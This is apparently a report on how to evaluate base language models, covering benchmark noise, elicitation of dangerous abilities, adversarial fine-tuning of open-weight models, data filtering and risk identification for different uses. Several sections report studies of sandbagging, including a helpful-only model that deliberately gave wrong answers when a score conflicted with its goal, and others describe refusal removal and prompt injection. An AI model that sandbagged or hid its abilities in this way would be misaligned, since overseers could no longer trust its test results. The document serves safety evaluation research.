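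Accuracy and the multiple-choice format were of little use for assessing the small models but considerably more useful for the larger ones. The trend may well continue in frontier models, but this study can't establish that because it had only three larger models, with different training data and budgets, and could compare formats only in Finnish and Norwegian. Qian and colleagues also point out that a set-up can do well on all three properties and still measure something narrow.

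### Averaging checkpoints and repeating attempts

The Ling Team also selects benchmarks for its Ling 2.0 models, which have up to a trillion parameters. According to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), its report on those models, a benchmark's scores must be stable during training and consistent with performance after post-training. If a benchmark fails either condition, the team adapts it with a fill-in-the-blank format or a prompt that relies less on instructions.

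The team then reduces noise with a method from *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025). Part of the method is to average the weights of the last few checkpoints and test the resulting model, while training continues from the latest unaveraged checkpoint. If each checkpoint is an ideal model plus independent noise, averaging *N* of them divides the variance of that noise by *N*. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their history, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

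The other part is to let the model attempt each problem many times and estimate pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A problem that the model solves one time in ten has a pass@16 of about 81%. Pass@16 is a sensible measure of the model's capability if the user can try repeatedly and recognise a correct answer, but a poor measure of its reliability.

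Wang and colleagues measured how consistently later checkpoints scored above earlier ones, on a scale where 1 means always and 0 means the order is random. They averaged this over four mathematics and code benchmarks. For a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, the average was 0.65 with ordinary testing, 0.73 with five averaged checkpoints, 0.72 with pass@16 and 0.81 with both. But for a mixture-of-experts model with 4 billion parameters, pass@16 alone lowered the figure on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 0.80 to 0.66. Their variance formula also implies that pass@*k* makes scores less variable on problems a model often solves but can make them more variable on problems it rarely solves.

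Anything that smooths the curve also improves the result on this measure, even if the smoothing hides a real fault. A K2-Horizon checkpoint that temporarily lost 28 points on MMLU-Pro might have looked much better once averaged with its neighbours. If the developer releases an ordinary checkpoint, the averaged model also differs from the one people will use. The Ling Team avoids this mismatch because its final base model is an average of 32 checkpoints. Other testers should run at least some tests on the exact weights that people will use.

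### Testing after light fine-tuning

All these methods test the base model as it is. The 801 team also wanted to know what its model could do after post-training, so it gave checkpoints the same light fine-tuning before testing them. The fine-tuning data consisted of about 2 billion tokens each of mathematics, science and code, plus a small amount of instruction-following data. As a check, the team fine-tuned the Qwen3-30B-A3B base model once on the same data. The fine-tuned model scored higher than Qwen's own post-trained version on 10 of 13 benchmarks.

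Fine-tuning showed the team that its model was still improving even when the base scores were flat. Between 4.1 trillion and 7 trillion tokens of pretraining, the base model's average score stayed near 61, but the average after fine-tuning rose from 65.34 to 66.83. Between 8.1 trillion and 11.5 trillion tokens, the base average fluctuated around 65, while the fine-tuned average rose from 70.54 to 72.93. The team calls these plateaus in the base scores "false stagnation". A developer who saw only the base scores might have stopped training early or changed the method needlessly.

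The team fine-tuned each checkpoint with only one random seed, so small differences could be chance. Chance is a harder explanation for the whole pattern, because the fine-tuned score rose in eight of the nine steps between the ten checkpoints tested from the later part of training. A more serious problem is that the two averages come from different benchmarks. The base average includes seven tests of common sense and basic facts, and the fine-tuned average includes recent mathematics competitions. A model could stop improving on the first kind of question and keep improving on the second even if it were never fine-tuned. To separate these explanations, the team would need to run the same tests before and after fine-tuning.

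Fine-tuning also changed the order of the checkpoints. Among 13 checkpoints from earlier in training, the rank correlation between base and fine-tuned scores was 0.796, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The checkpoint with the best base score came third after fine-tuning, and the one with the sixth-best came first. Among the ten later checkpoints, the correlation was 0.438, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with so few checkpoints. Their base scores differed by at most 1.2 points, so a little noise could have reordered them.

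To compare different base models, the team measured how quickly each one improves with fine-tuning, which it calls learning aptitude. It fine-tuned the models on the same data from one field, tested them at intervals and fitted a line to each model's scores:

s(*N*) = *b* + *k* log₁₀(*N*/*N*₀)

Here s(*N*) is the score after *N* steps of fine-tuning, and *N*₀ is the number of steps before the first test. *b* is the fitted score at that first test, and *k* is the gain from ten times as much data. Reaching a target score s* should therefore take *N*₀ × 10^((s* − *b*)/*k*) steps. If *b* is 30, *k* is 10 and the first test comes after 50 steps, the model should reach a score of 50 after 5,000 steps.

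On BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions, the 801 model started at 31.32 and Qwen3-30B-A3B at 40.04. But the 801 model gained 8.62 points for each tenfold increase in fine-tuning, compared with 3.33 for Qwen, and finished ahead by 48.65 to 46.26. Extrapolating from the starting scores at these rates would have put the crossover near step 2,450, but the 801 model was ahead from step 697, so this method gives only a rough estimate of when one model will overtake another.

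On SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic software engineering tasks, Qwen scored zero at every test up to step 120 and reached 8.76 by step 1,922. A tester who stopped at step 120 would have concluded that it couldn't do such tasks. The 801 model rose from 26.95 to 43.37. Its pretraining included many records of agents doing software work, so its advantage may reflect earlier exposure to such work as well as an ability to learn quickly.

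For its remaining measure, which needs no fine-tuning, the team runs each benchmark in every available format and keeps the best score. This is reasonable for measuring capability, because success in one format is evidence of capability even if the model fails in another. But the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. With four equally good formats and independent errors, it will on average be about one standard deviation above the true value. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the format with one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

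### Relying on base-model scores alone

Base scores can support broad comparisons between models. When the 801 team fine-tuned six base models on the same data, the models ranked in the same order by average score on 13 general benchmarks as they had before fine-tuning on a partly different set of 13. The gaps between them changed, and the 801 model's lead over Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 7.0 points to 3.1. The ranking did change on five specialised tests, which covered long documents, factual knowledge and learning from context. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, third of the six as a base model, came last on these, just behind Gemma 4.

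Comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints are much less reliable. A tester can't interpret a gap of a point or two without knowing how much scores vary between late checkpoints. Even a clear difference may disappear after fine-tuning.

The absolute level of a score is even harder to interpret. If leaked questions and lucky guesses are unlikely, a high score is good evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score depends heavily on the test. A tester who receives only scores should therefore ask for the formats, prompts and number of attempts behind them, results from several late checkpoints, and results after at least two different amounts of fine-tuning. Without this information, a low score is a poor reason to rule out any ability, including a dangerous one.

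Light fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining. The 801 team's fine-tuning data amounted to about 0.05% of its pretraining tokens. With this fine-tuning alone, the model averaged 58.4% on four benchmarks for agents, while the best of seven fully post-trained models averaged 50.2%. Without KernelBench, a test of writing code for AI chips, the best rival would have been slightly ahead. Even so, a small amount of fine-tuning had brought the model close to the best post-trained models of similar size. The team used no reinforcement learning, so the model's full capability may be higher.

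## Testing for dangerous abilities before safeguards are added

Developers look for dangerous abilities mainly in biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and autonomous action, which includes doing AI research without human help. Ideally, they would have an upper bound on how much the model could help anyone. If even an expert with time and money couldn't get serious help, the developer could release the model without relying on safeguards. Capability tests give only lower bounds, so testers try to raise them until they believe they are close to the model's actual limit.

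A refusal doesn't show the limit of a model's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A tester with access only to Fable would see it refuse work that Mythos does.

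Anthropic bases its judgments about danger on the more permissive version. In its *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

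Such judgments draw on many kinds of tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by a non-profit that studies biological risks, covers written questions, long tasks for agents, and conversations with virologists. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered about 61% of the questions on a test of practical virology, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. When SecureBio asked the model to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers alone, it sometimes beat the published results.

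Autonomous ability is harder to score. METR (2026), which specialises in testing it, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgment mainly on one task, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR also thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

### The base model or a helpful-only model

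Some safety researchers want developers to test base models as well as finished assistants, because post-training may suppress an ability rather than remove it. They compare this to a chess program rewarded for hard-fought games and punished for winning. The program would nearly always lose, so its rating would be low, but it would need a good understanding of chess to keep the games close.

Critics reply that post-training strengthens most of the abilities that matter rather than concealing them, because developers want their models to be good at programming and long tasks. Base models do badly on long, open-ended tasks even with careful prompts, as an early trial of GPT-4's base model as an agent suggested. Concealment is more plausible for weapons, because assistants refuse to help with them, but testers can avoid these refusals by using a helpful-only model. The critics expect such a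 model to outscore the base model, and at least some supporters of base-model testing agree.

There is good evidence that refusals hide abilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on long-form questions about biological threats. The version trained for release scored zero because it refused to answer. A version the researchers trained further scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Some of that gain came from new training in biology, but most of the improvement across the biology tests came from removing refusals and better use of a web browser.

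The critics are also right about long tasks. The base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B solved no realistic software engineering tasks until it had been fine-tuned for a while. An earlier test would have missed that ability as completely as a test of the released gpt-oss missed its knowledge of biology.

The helpful-only model therefore gives the better bound for agents. The base model is still useful for testing knowledge, because a tester can compare the probabilities it assigns to different answers without a reply. It may also reveal abilities that nobody thought to test in an assistant. Users of GPT-4's base model have reported that it identified a draft's author from the text alone, although these reports are anecdotal.

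Even a helpful-only model may perform well below the limit of its dangerous abilities, because it was trained to comply with requests and not in any particular dangerous skill. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a 2025 essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues for testing versions trained on specific dangerous tasks. The essay found that OpenAI was the only leading company that had committed to testing such versions, and that there was limited evidence it was doing so.

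Researchers test how well elicitation works on models deliberately built to hide an ability. A password-locked model, for example, performs well only if the prompt contains a password, so the researchers know what a successful tester should find. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which both prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities. It also reports a method that leaves the weights unchanged and matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven locked models. Because the two methods work differently, testers can use each to check the other.

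These results may be too encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also had success with training, but warns that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that deliberately underperform (sandbag) because of goals they have developed. The study had only ten models and one team of testers, so it could offer no statistical guarantees. Nobody can yet put a reliable margin of error on a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

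### Checking the model used for the test

Developers don't train base models to refuse, but some base models refuse anyway. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports an experiment with 100 harmful requests and three small, older models. On average, the base versions refused 48% of the requests and the chat versions refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models' refusals depended on what was asked.

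Base models may refuse harmful requests because recent pretraining data contains conversations in which assistants refuse. This can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1, whose training data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests it was given. Its refusals were often short statements that it didn't understand or didn't know how to help. A refusal is a plausible continuation of a harmful request even without examples from chatbots.

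The light fine-tuning that testers use to get answers from base models can hide dangerous abilities. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) describes base models whose instruction training consisted only of harmless mathematics conversations. They learned to follow instructions on other topics too, but some often refused harmful requests. A tester who fine-tunes a model this way could therefore measure its mathematical ability fairly but underestimate its knowledge of weapons.

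The same study found faults in existing helpful-only models. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests, though it was supposed to comply. A helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B suggested dangerous or criminal acts and wrote of wanting world domination. The most worrying result for testers was that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 deliberately gave wrong answers much more often than the ordinary version in an arithmetic test where the prompt gave the model a goal and implied that a high score would interfere with it. The ordinary version often recognised the situation as a test.

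The researchers reduced many of these problems by training models on a written description of a consistent helpful-only character. But when that training included synthetic documents about the character, the models sandbagged more, occasionally without an assigned goal. OpenAI had found a related problem in 2025 when it rewarded versions of its o3-mini model for incorrect answers or insecure code. The models began to misbehave more broadly, most strongly in a helpful-only version.

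A low score from a helpful-only model is hard to interpret unless the tester has at least counted the model's remaining refusals and confirmed that it does as well as the finished assistant on difficult but harmless tasks. It is also worth testing the model for sandbagging, though a model that passes may still sandbag elsewhere.

### Results with and without safeguards

Testing only the unrestricted model does not show whether the safeguards work. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should publish results from before and after safeguards are added, because the right decision depends on both.

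| | Safeguarded model refuses dangerous requests | Safeguarded model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Release is probably safe, even with open weights | Release may be safe, but stronger models will need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous ability found** | Restricted access may be safe, but releasing the weights is not | No release until the safeguards improve |

They illustrated this with four then-current models. Since they had no access to versions without safeguards, they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons, which the finished assistants almost never refused. They then turned the questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%.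 GPT-4o complied with about half of the 39 unsafe requests, and the other three models with 10–15%.

If 60% accuracy counts as dangerous, both o1 and GPT-4o are dangerously capable. OpenAI would then need to protect o1's weights and guard against fine-tuning, while GPT-4o would need better safeguards before any release. If the limit is 80%, all four models might be acceptable. Both limits are arbitrary, and answering multiple-choice chemistry questions is far from being able to make a weapon. With only 39 requests, the test shows a clear difference between GPT-4o and the other three models but can't rank those three.

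One objection is that a safety case needs to show only that the unrestricted model can't do anything dangerous or that its safeguards are reliable, not both. Bowen and colleagues answer that developers also need to plan for stronger models and for safeguards that fail. This is persuasive, particularly since neither claim is ever certain. They also acknowledge that an unrestricted model is dangerous if someone steals it, so a developer that creates one for testing has to protect it.

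A survey of company reports found that OpenAI had published results for o1 from both before and after safeguards were added. Anthropic had published only results from a "low-refusal" version, Google only results with safeguards, and Meta a single vague sentence about chemical and biological risks. Practice has since improved at some companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports agent tests run without the product's extra safeguards. Anthropic used a helpful-only version for one test, which measured how well the model could run a covert influence campaign.

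SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra is a better example because it compares several configurations of the same checkpoint. One had no biological safeguards. Another kept the model's refusal training but not the separate classifier programs that block dangerous exchanges. Others had the product's full safeguards. SecureBio tested whether these configurations, acting as agents, could evade the screening that companies apply to synthetic DNA orders.

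Without any safeguards, the model scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. With full safeguards, it refused every request. With only the classifiers turned off, it refused 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. Testing only the full system would have missed the fault because the classifiers hid it, and testing only the unrestricted model would have missed it too.

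The comparison also helps to check the effect of SecureBio's decision to leave refused questions out of its knowledge scores. If a model refused mostly the hardest questions, this would make it look more capable than it is. But the four configurations all scored between about 59% and 62% on the virology test, so refusals made little difference there.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Anyone with the weights of an open-weight model can train it further, yet developers used to estimate the danger of a release from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI instead fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

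They imagined an adversary who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to comply with harmful requests, a second to excel at biology with a web browser, and a third to excel at hacking competitions. They left out AI self-improvement because they thought the model would be far from dangerous in that area even after a little more training.

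OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the tests to answer. The first was whether an adversary could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means that the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

For the first question, the researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. For biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3. Gpt-oss beat this version by one point on a test of tacit knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. It also did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The non-profit SecureBio worked with OpenAI to run its own tests as an outside check, and the two models did about equally well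 on them on average.

In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved little. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on professional-level hacking challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but much less so for an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

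For the second question, the researchers compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but often by a small margin. On most tests, at least one of the other models matched or nearly matched the version of gpt-oss without fine-tuning or a browser. The researchers did not fine-tune the other models for biology, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached High, and the company released it.

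The study is much stronger evidence than a refusal rate, but the researchers list several reasons they may have underestimated the model's abilities. Their training data was small and left out some skills, such as finding unknown flaws in real software, and their agents used basic tools. They also didn't test whether more pretraining on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out would help. In cybersecurity, most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. Better general training or scaffolding could therefore make the model more dangerous without teaching it anything new about hacking.

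Comparing a new model with existing open models can also miss risk that builds up gradually. If each release is only three points better than the best one before it, ten releases add 30 points, although none looks like a significant advance. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

Later releases have followed the same approach to different degrees. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study of worst-case abilities. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. But its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives no scores for the versions with suppressed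 refusals, so readers can't judge how close the decision was.

The Chinese developer Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, first to vetted security partners for testing, then more widely, and finally as published weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. Its account of the GLM-5.3 release mentions safety evaluations but doesn't specify whether they included fine-tuning.

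There is now fairly wide agreement that developers should run such tests, but not on how to run them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for analysis under malicious fine-tuning, but says it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. Another open question is which version of the model to start from. OpenAI started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss. A developer that also publishes its base model, as the K2 Team did, should test what an adversary could build from that too.

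### Dangerous knowledge that a model lacks but can look up

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the pretraining data. Testers then have to find out whether the knowledge is missing and whether its absence makes the model safe. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained base models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data and compared them. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents.

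On a test of weapons-related biology, the filtered models scored at about chance when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to full answers. They did better on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for that format. Their other abilities showed no decline. They also resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times the amount that safeguards added after pretraining had withstood.

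Less thorough filtering may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found its biology scores in line with those of o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. How long the effects of filtering last also varies. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins, but retraining on the removed protein families restored their performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost about $80 in chip time.

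The two studies differ in the type of model, its size and the data needed for retraining, so their results don't contradict each other. But they show that a developer can't assume its filter will last just because another developer's did. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason to release weights. Anyone who makes that argument should have tested the filter on the model being released.

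A model may be able to use knowledge that was filtered out of its training data if that knowledge is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly when they saw only the question, but well when they also saw a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of such material stopped the passages from helping, but no defence held up when the researchers both supplied the passages and retrained the models.

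The questions were easy for anyone who had the passage, so the result doesn't show that the models could plan or carry out anything dangerous. It does show that a model that seems to lack dangerous knowledge when tested alone can answer the same questions, with no change to its weights, once it has the right document. A developer that plans to add web search, or to release weights to people who can add it themselves, therefore needs the open-book result.

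## Deciding which risks to test for when uses differ

No test plan can cover every use of a base model, so testers must choose a limited number of risks. The difficulty is to avoid simply picking the ones that are easiest to measure.

Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025) note in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that published catalogues of AI risks run from ten entries to thousands, and that benchmarks exist for individual risks. They found much less guidance on which risks matter for a particular use. A model that occasionally writes a false summary is a small problem for someone choosing a film but a serious one for someone signing a contract. The researchers therefore start from the use and treat the model as only one source of risk.

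### From a use to a list of risks

The framework divides a planned application into six parts, each of which can add risks. The first two are the use case, which determines which special laws apply, and the use itself, which determines which of the risks matter. The third, context, covers who works with the model, who receives its output and where that output goes next. For example, sharing an analysis of job interviews outside the company creates risks that keeping it internal doesn't. The remaining parts are the model, its training and fine-tuning data, and the prompt, which includes the application's standing instructions and what the user types.

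To turn this into a procedure, the researchers took five risks from an IBM catalogue: invented facts, toxic output, personal information in the data, restrictions in the model's terms of use, and prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions into the model's input to make it do something its operator didn't intend. A panel of five specialists listed 14 conditions under which these risks could arise, and the researchers turned them into questions. They split the questions into three questionnaires because no one person in an organisation is likely to know all the answers. Whoever plans the application fills in the first. Data scientists fill in the second when the organisation acquires a model, and the third once it has chosen both the model and its use.

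The paper's example is a chatbot that answers questions at a tourist attraction's visitor centre. The project's owner describes the problem, the users and anyone else the output may affect, then answers three yes-or-no questions. Will the input include text that people write? Could there be malicious users outside the company? Could those users send inputs and see the outputs? All three answers are yes, so prompt injection goes on the list. A data scientist then checks whether the model's developer filtered hateful or abusive text out of the training data. If the documentation doesn't mention filtering and there are no benchmark results, the researchers would list toxic output too, since they have no evidence against that risk. Finally, the data scientist checks that the model's terms permit the use.

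This method produces a list of potential risks, but people still have to decide which are relevant and how urgent they are, a step the researchers leave out of scope. They also set aside effects on jobs, communities and the environment, which don't belong to any one part of the system. They worked through only five risks and report no trial on real projects, so it is unclear how many risks the method would miss.

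The questions about prompt injection have at least one gap. They would not flag a coding assistant that only staff can use, because it has no outside users. But an outsider could hide instructions in a web page or code library that the assistant reads. A better question is whether anyone untrusted can influence the input at all.

Companies have found two ways to shorten such lists. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a programme in Singapore that paired companies using AI applications with specialist testing firms. Some pairs started with a comprehensive catalogue of risks and rated each one for their application. Others began without a catalogue and asked what mattered most to the company and the people affected. The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, found that the second approach was often faster, but companies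 may have to justify their choices afterwards.

For each remaining risk, the tester needs a measure, a set of inputs and a way to judge the outputs. The tester should decide in advance what result counts as a failure. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* gives guidance on that decision and on how much testing different contexts require.

The developer of a base model can't fill in the first questionnaire because the model has no single use to describe. But the developer can go through the procedure for a few contrasting uses that differ in who could be harmed, what data the system handles and what it can do without a person's approval. The developer's plan should cover risks that come up in most of these uses. The developer can leave a risk that comes up in only one use to whoever builds that application, unless the harm would be so severe that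 testing should not wait until the application exists.

### One model in three uses

Suppose three companies build on the same base model. The first uses it to score recorded job interviews, the second uses it to answer customers' help-desk questions, and the third gives it access to internal systems and uses it to write code.

| | Scoring interviews | Answering help-desk questions | Writing code with system access |
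|---|---|---|---|
| **Main harm** | Unfair or arbitrary rejection | Wrong advice, offensive replies, leaked personal details | Insecure code, leaked secrets, damage to live systems |
| **People exposed** | Applicants | Customers and anyone who relies on their information | The company, its staff and its customers |
| **Test** | Compare scores between groups for each job, and with expert ratings | Ask ordinary and hostile questions, and check replies against company documents | Set realistic tasks in an isolated copy that contains fake secrets and hidden malicious instructions |
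| **Who can run it** | The vendor or employer, or an auditor with applicants' data | The company, or a tester with access to the chatbot and documents | The company, or a tester with access to the isolated copy |
| **What tests of the base model already tell** | Its language skills and some of its stereotypes | Its general knowledge, language skills and some of the private data it memorised | Its ability to program and to find security flaws |

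The last row can save work. If a model still handles Malay badly after light fine-tuning, a Malaysian company can rule the model out before building anything. But the base model's results cannot replace testing for the specific use.

For interviews, the usual measure is the impact ratio, one group's success rate divided by that of a reference group, usually the most successful one. The Singapore programme included a candidate-screening tool from Mind Interview, a Taiwanese start-up. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025), the testing firm Fairly AI tested the tool with synthetic candidates who varied by sex, race and both together. Synthetic candidates are easy to produce in any number, but they may not resemble real ones.

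Eightfold's AI interviewer illustrates the problem. The company's *Responsible AI* page reports scoring rates of 0.754 for 1,250 men and 0.747 for 395 women in real interviews, an impact ratio of 0.990. The calculation leaves out 1,235 applicants, 43% of the total, whose gender the company didn't know. There was too little real data on race, so a language model played the candidates, and only their names indicated their race. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2026) warns that these simulated interviews may differ from real ones. Changing only the name also doesn't test whether an applicant's accent, schooling or way of telling a story affects the score.

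Pooling results can hide discrimination even when the data are real. If 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants are accepted for one job, and 50% and 30% for another, the pooled impact ratio is 1 when applicant numbers are equal. Fortune (2026) reports that in a study of a vendor's hiring algorithm, nearly 40,000 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of their total, went to positions where the outcomes counted as discriminatory under US federal guidelines. Combining positions into occupational groups was enough to hide this. An interview tool therefore needs a separate result for each job, which requires much more data.

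The tester also has to choose a definition of fairness. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in how often the tool wrongly predicted that someone would reoffend. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning a given score implied the same risk whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica and the developer reached opposite conclusions from the same data because they defined fairness differently.

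Help-desk tests depend mainly on the company's own documents. Even a knowledgeable model may not know the current refund policy, so the application has to find the policy and give it to the model. If the search finds the right document 90% of the time and the model answers correctly from it 95% of the time, about 86% of customers get a correct answer based on the policy, and even a perfect model could raise that only to 90%.

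A chatbot can also fail by refusing too many requests. For a virtual assistant at Singapore's Changi Airport, testers measured how many of the refused requests it should have answered. Standards for acceptable replies can vary by country too. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), about a customer-service chatbot in Malaysia, describes a grey zone where the acceptability of a reply depends on cultural norms and legal precedents. Fourtitude, the company behind the chatbot, supplied sample prompts on sensitive local topics, and the testing firm AIDX used them to generate attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded was hard to interpret without figures for comparable chatbots.

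The coding system needs tests of its actions as well as its code. In the Singapore programme, the firm Parasoft checked code rewritten by an AI assistant against standard security rules. That test suits an assistant that only writes code, but an agent with access to company systems could open a file of passwords, finish its task correctly and still pass. The AI Security Institute describes a joint testing exercise in which evaluators concluded that they had to assess an agent's whole course of action, because its reasoning can reveal unsafe behaviour even when the outcome is harmless.

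Access rights need their own test. The AI Verify Foundation's *HTX x Knovel* (2025) describes tests of an assistant for staff at HTX, a Singapore government agency. The testing firm used documents of varying sensitivity and prompts designed to extract confidential information. The same approach would work for a coding agent if the testers gave it accounts with different permissions and checked whether it revealed information to anyone not allowed to see it.

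### Whether safety is a property of the model

The weights in the three examples come from the same base model, but the dangers are very different. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with few exceptions, people can't answer safety questions by looking at a model alone.

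Their clearest example is a phishing email, which may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The text is ordinary, and the malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never sees. A model could reliably refuse phishing requests only by refusing to write emails. They make a similar argument about biology, where most of a would-be attacker's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work. Even a model that wrote only true statements could help a disinformation campaign, since the campaigners could add the misleading context themselves.

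Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, for example in email scanners. They still want experts to attack models in tests, to get early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They think any model can be misused, so they don't expect such tests to show otherwise. They also want outsiders to lead this work. A developer has little reason to search hard for a danger that it can't fix and would then have to admit.

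The essay is mainly about misuse, and it says the argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and prompt injection. It also accepts that some outputs are a problem regardless of use, such as child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replied that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or its setting, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Brundage and colleagues, whose auditing proposals appeared earlier, put more weight on the model. They argue that work on the model protects the many applications built on it, but that tests in context must accompany this work.

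These positions are mostly right about different risks. Work on the model is better when a fault is in the weights and can carry over into many uses, as with memorised addresses or a planted backdoor. A company that runs a help desk can't search the training data for poisoned documents, and a backdoor's trigger may never appear in its tests. A shared model can also repeat the same mistake in many places. The hiring study in Fortune found that the vendor's algorithms were highly correlated, so the same people could be rejected repeatedly.

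Narayanan and Kapoor are right about harms that depend on facts the model doesn't have. Phishing is one example, and the fairness of interview scores is another, because it depends on the job, the applicants and the employer's cut-off. Similarly, a help desk reply that serves the account holder well can breach their privacy if it goes to anyone else.

Testers need to check both the base model and the finished application for invented facts, toxic language and prompt injection. An application's builder can use the model's results to learn which problems to expect, but not to predict how often the application will fail.

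Dangerous abilities are the hardest to assign. Capability tests give only lower bounds, so testers can't prove that no one could use a model to plan a serious cyberattack. Such a proof would settle the question for every use. The essay's claim that dangerous biological information is already online carries less weight now that frontier models outscore experts on some practical questions in virology. The monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for companies that host models doesn't cover anyone running a private copy of public weights. A developer therefore has to test both the model and the most dangerous system that others could plausibly build around it.

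### How added components change behaviour

Most applications put several components between the model and the user. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe five ways in which these components change what a model does:

- They add information or abilities, as document search and tools do.
- They change how the model processes its input, as fine-tuning and standing instructions do.
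- They bring in a user's history and preferences.
- They block or remove material, as safety filters do.
- They change the format of the output.

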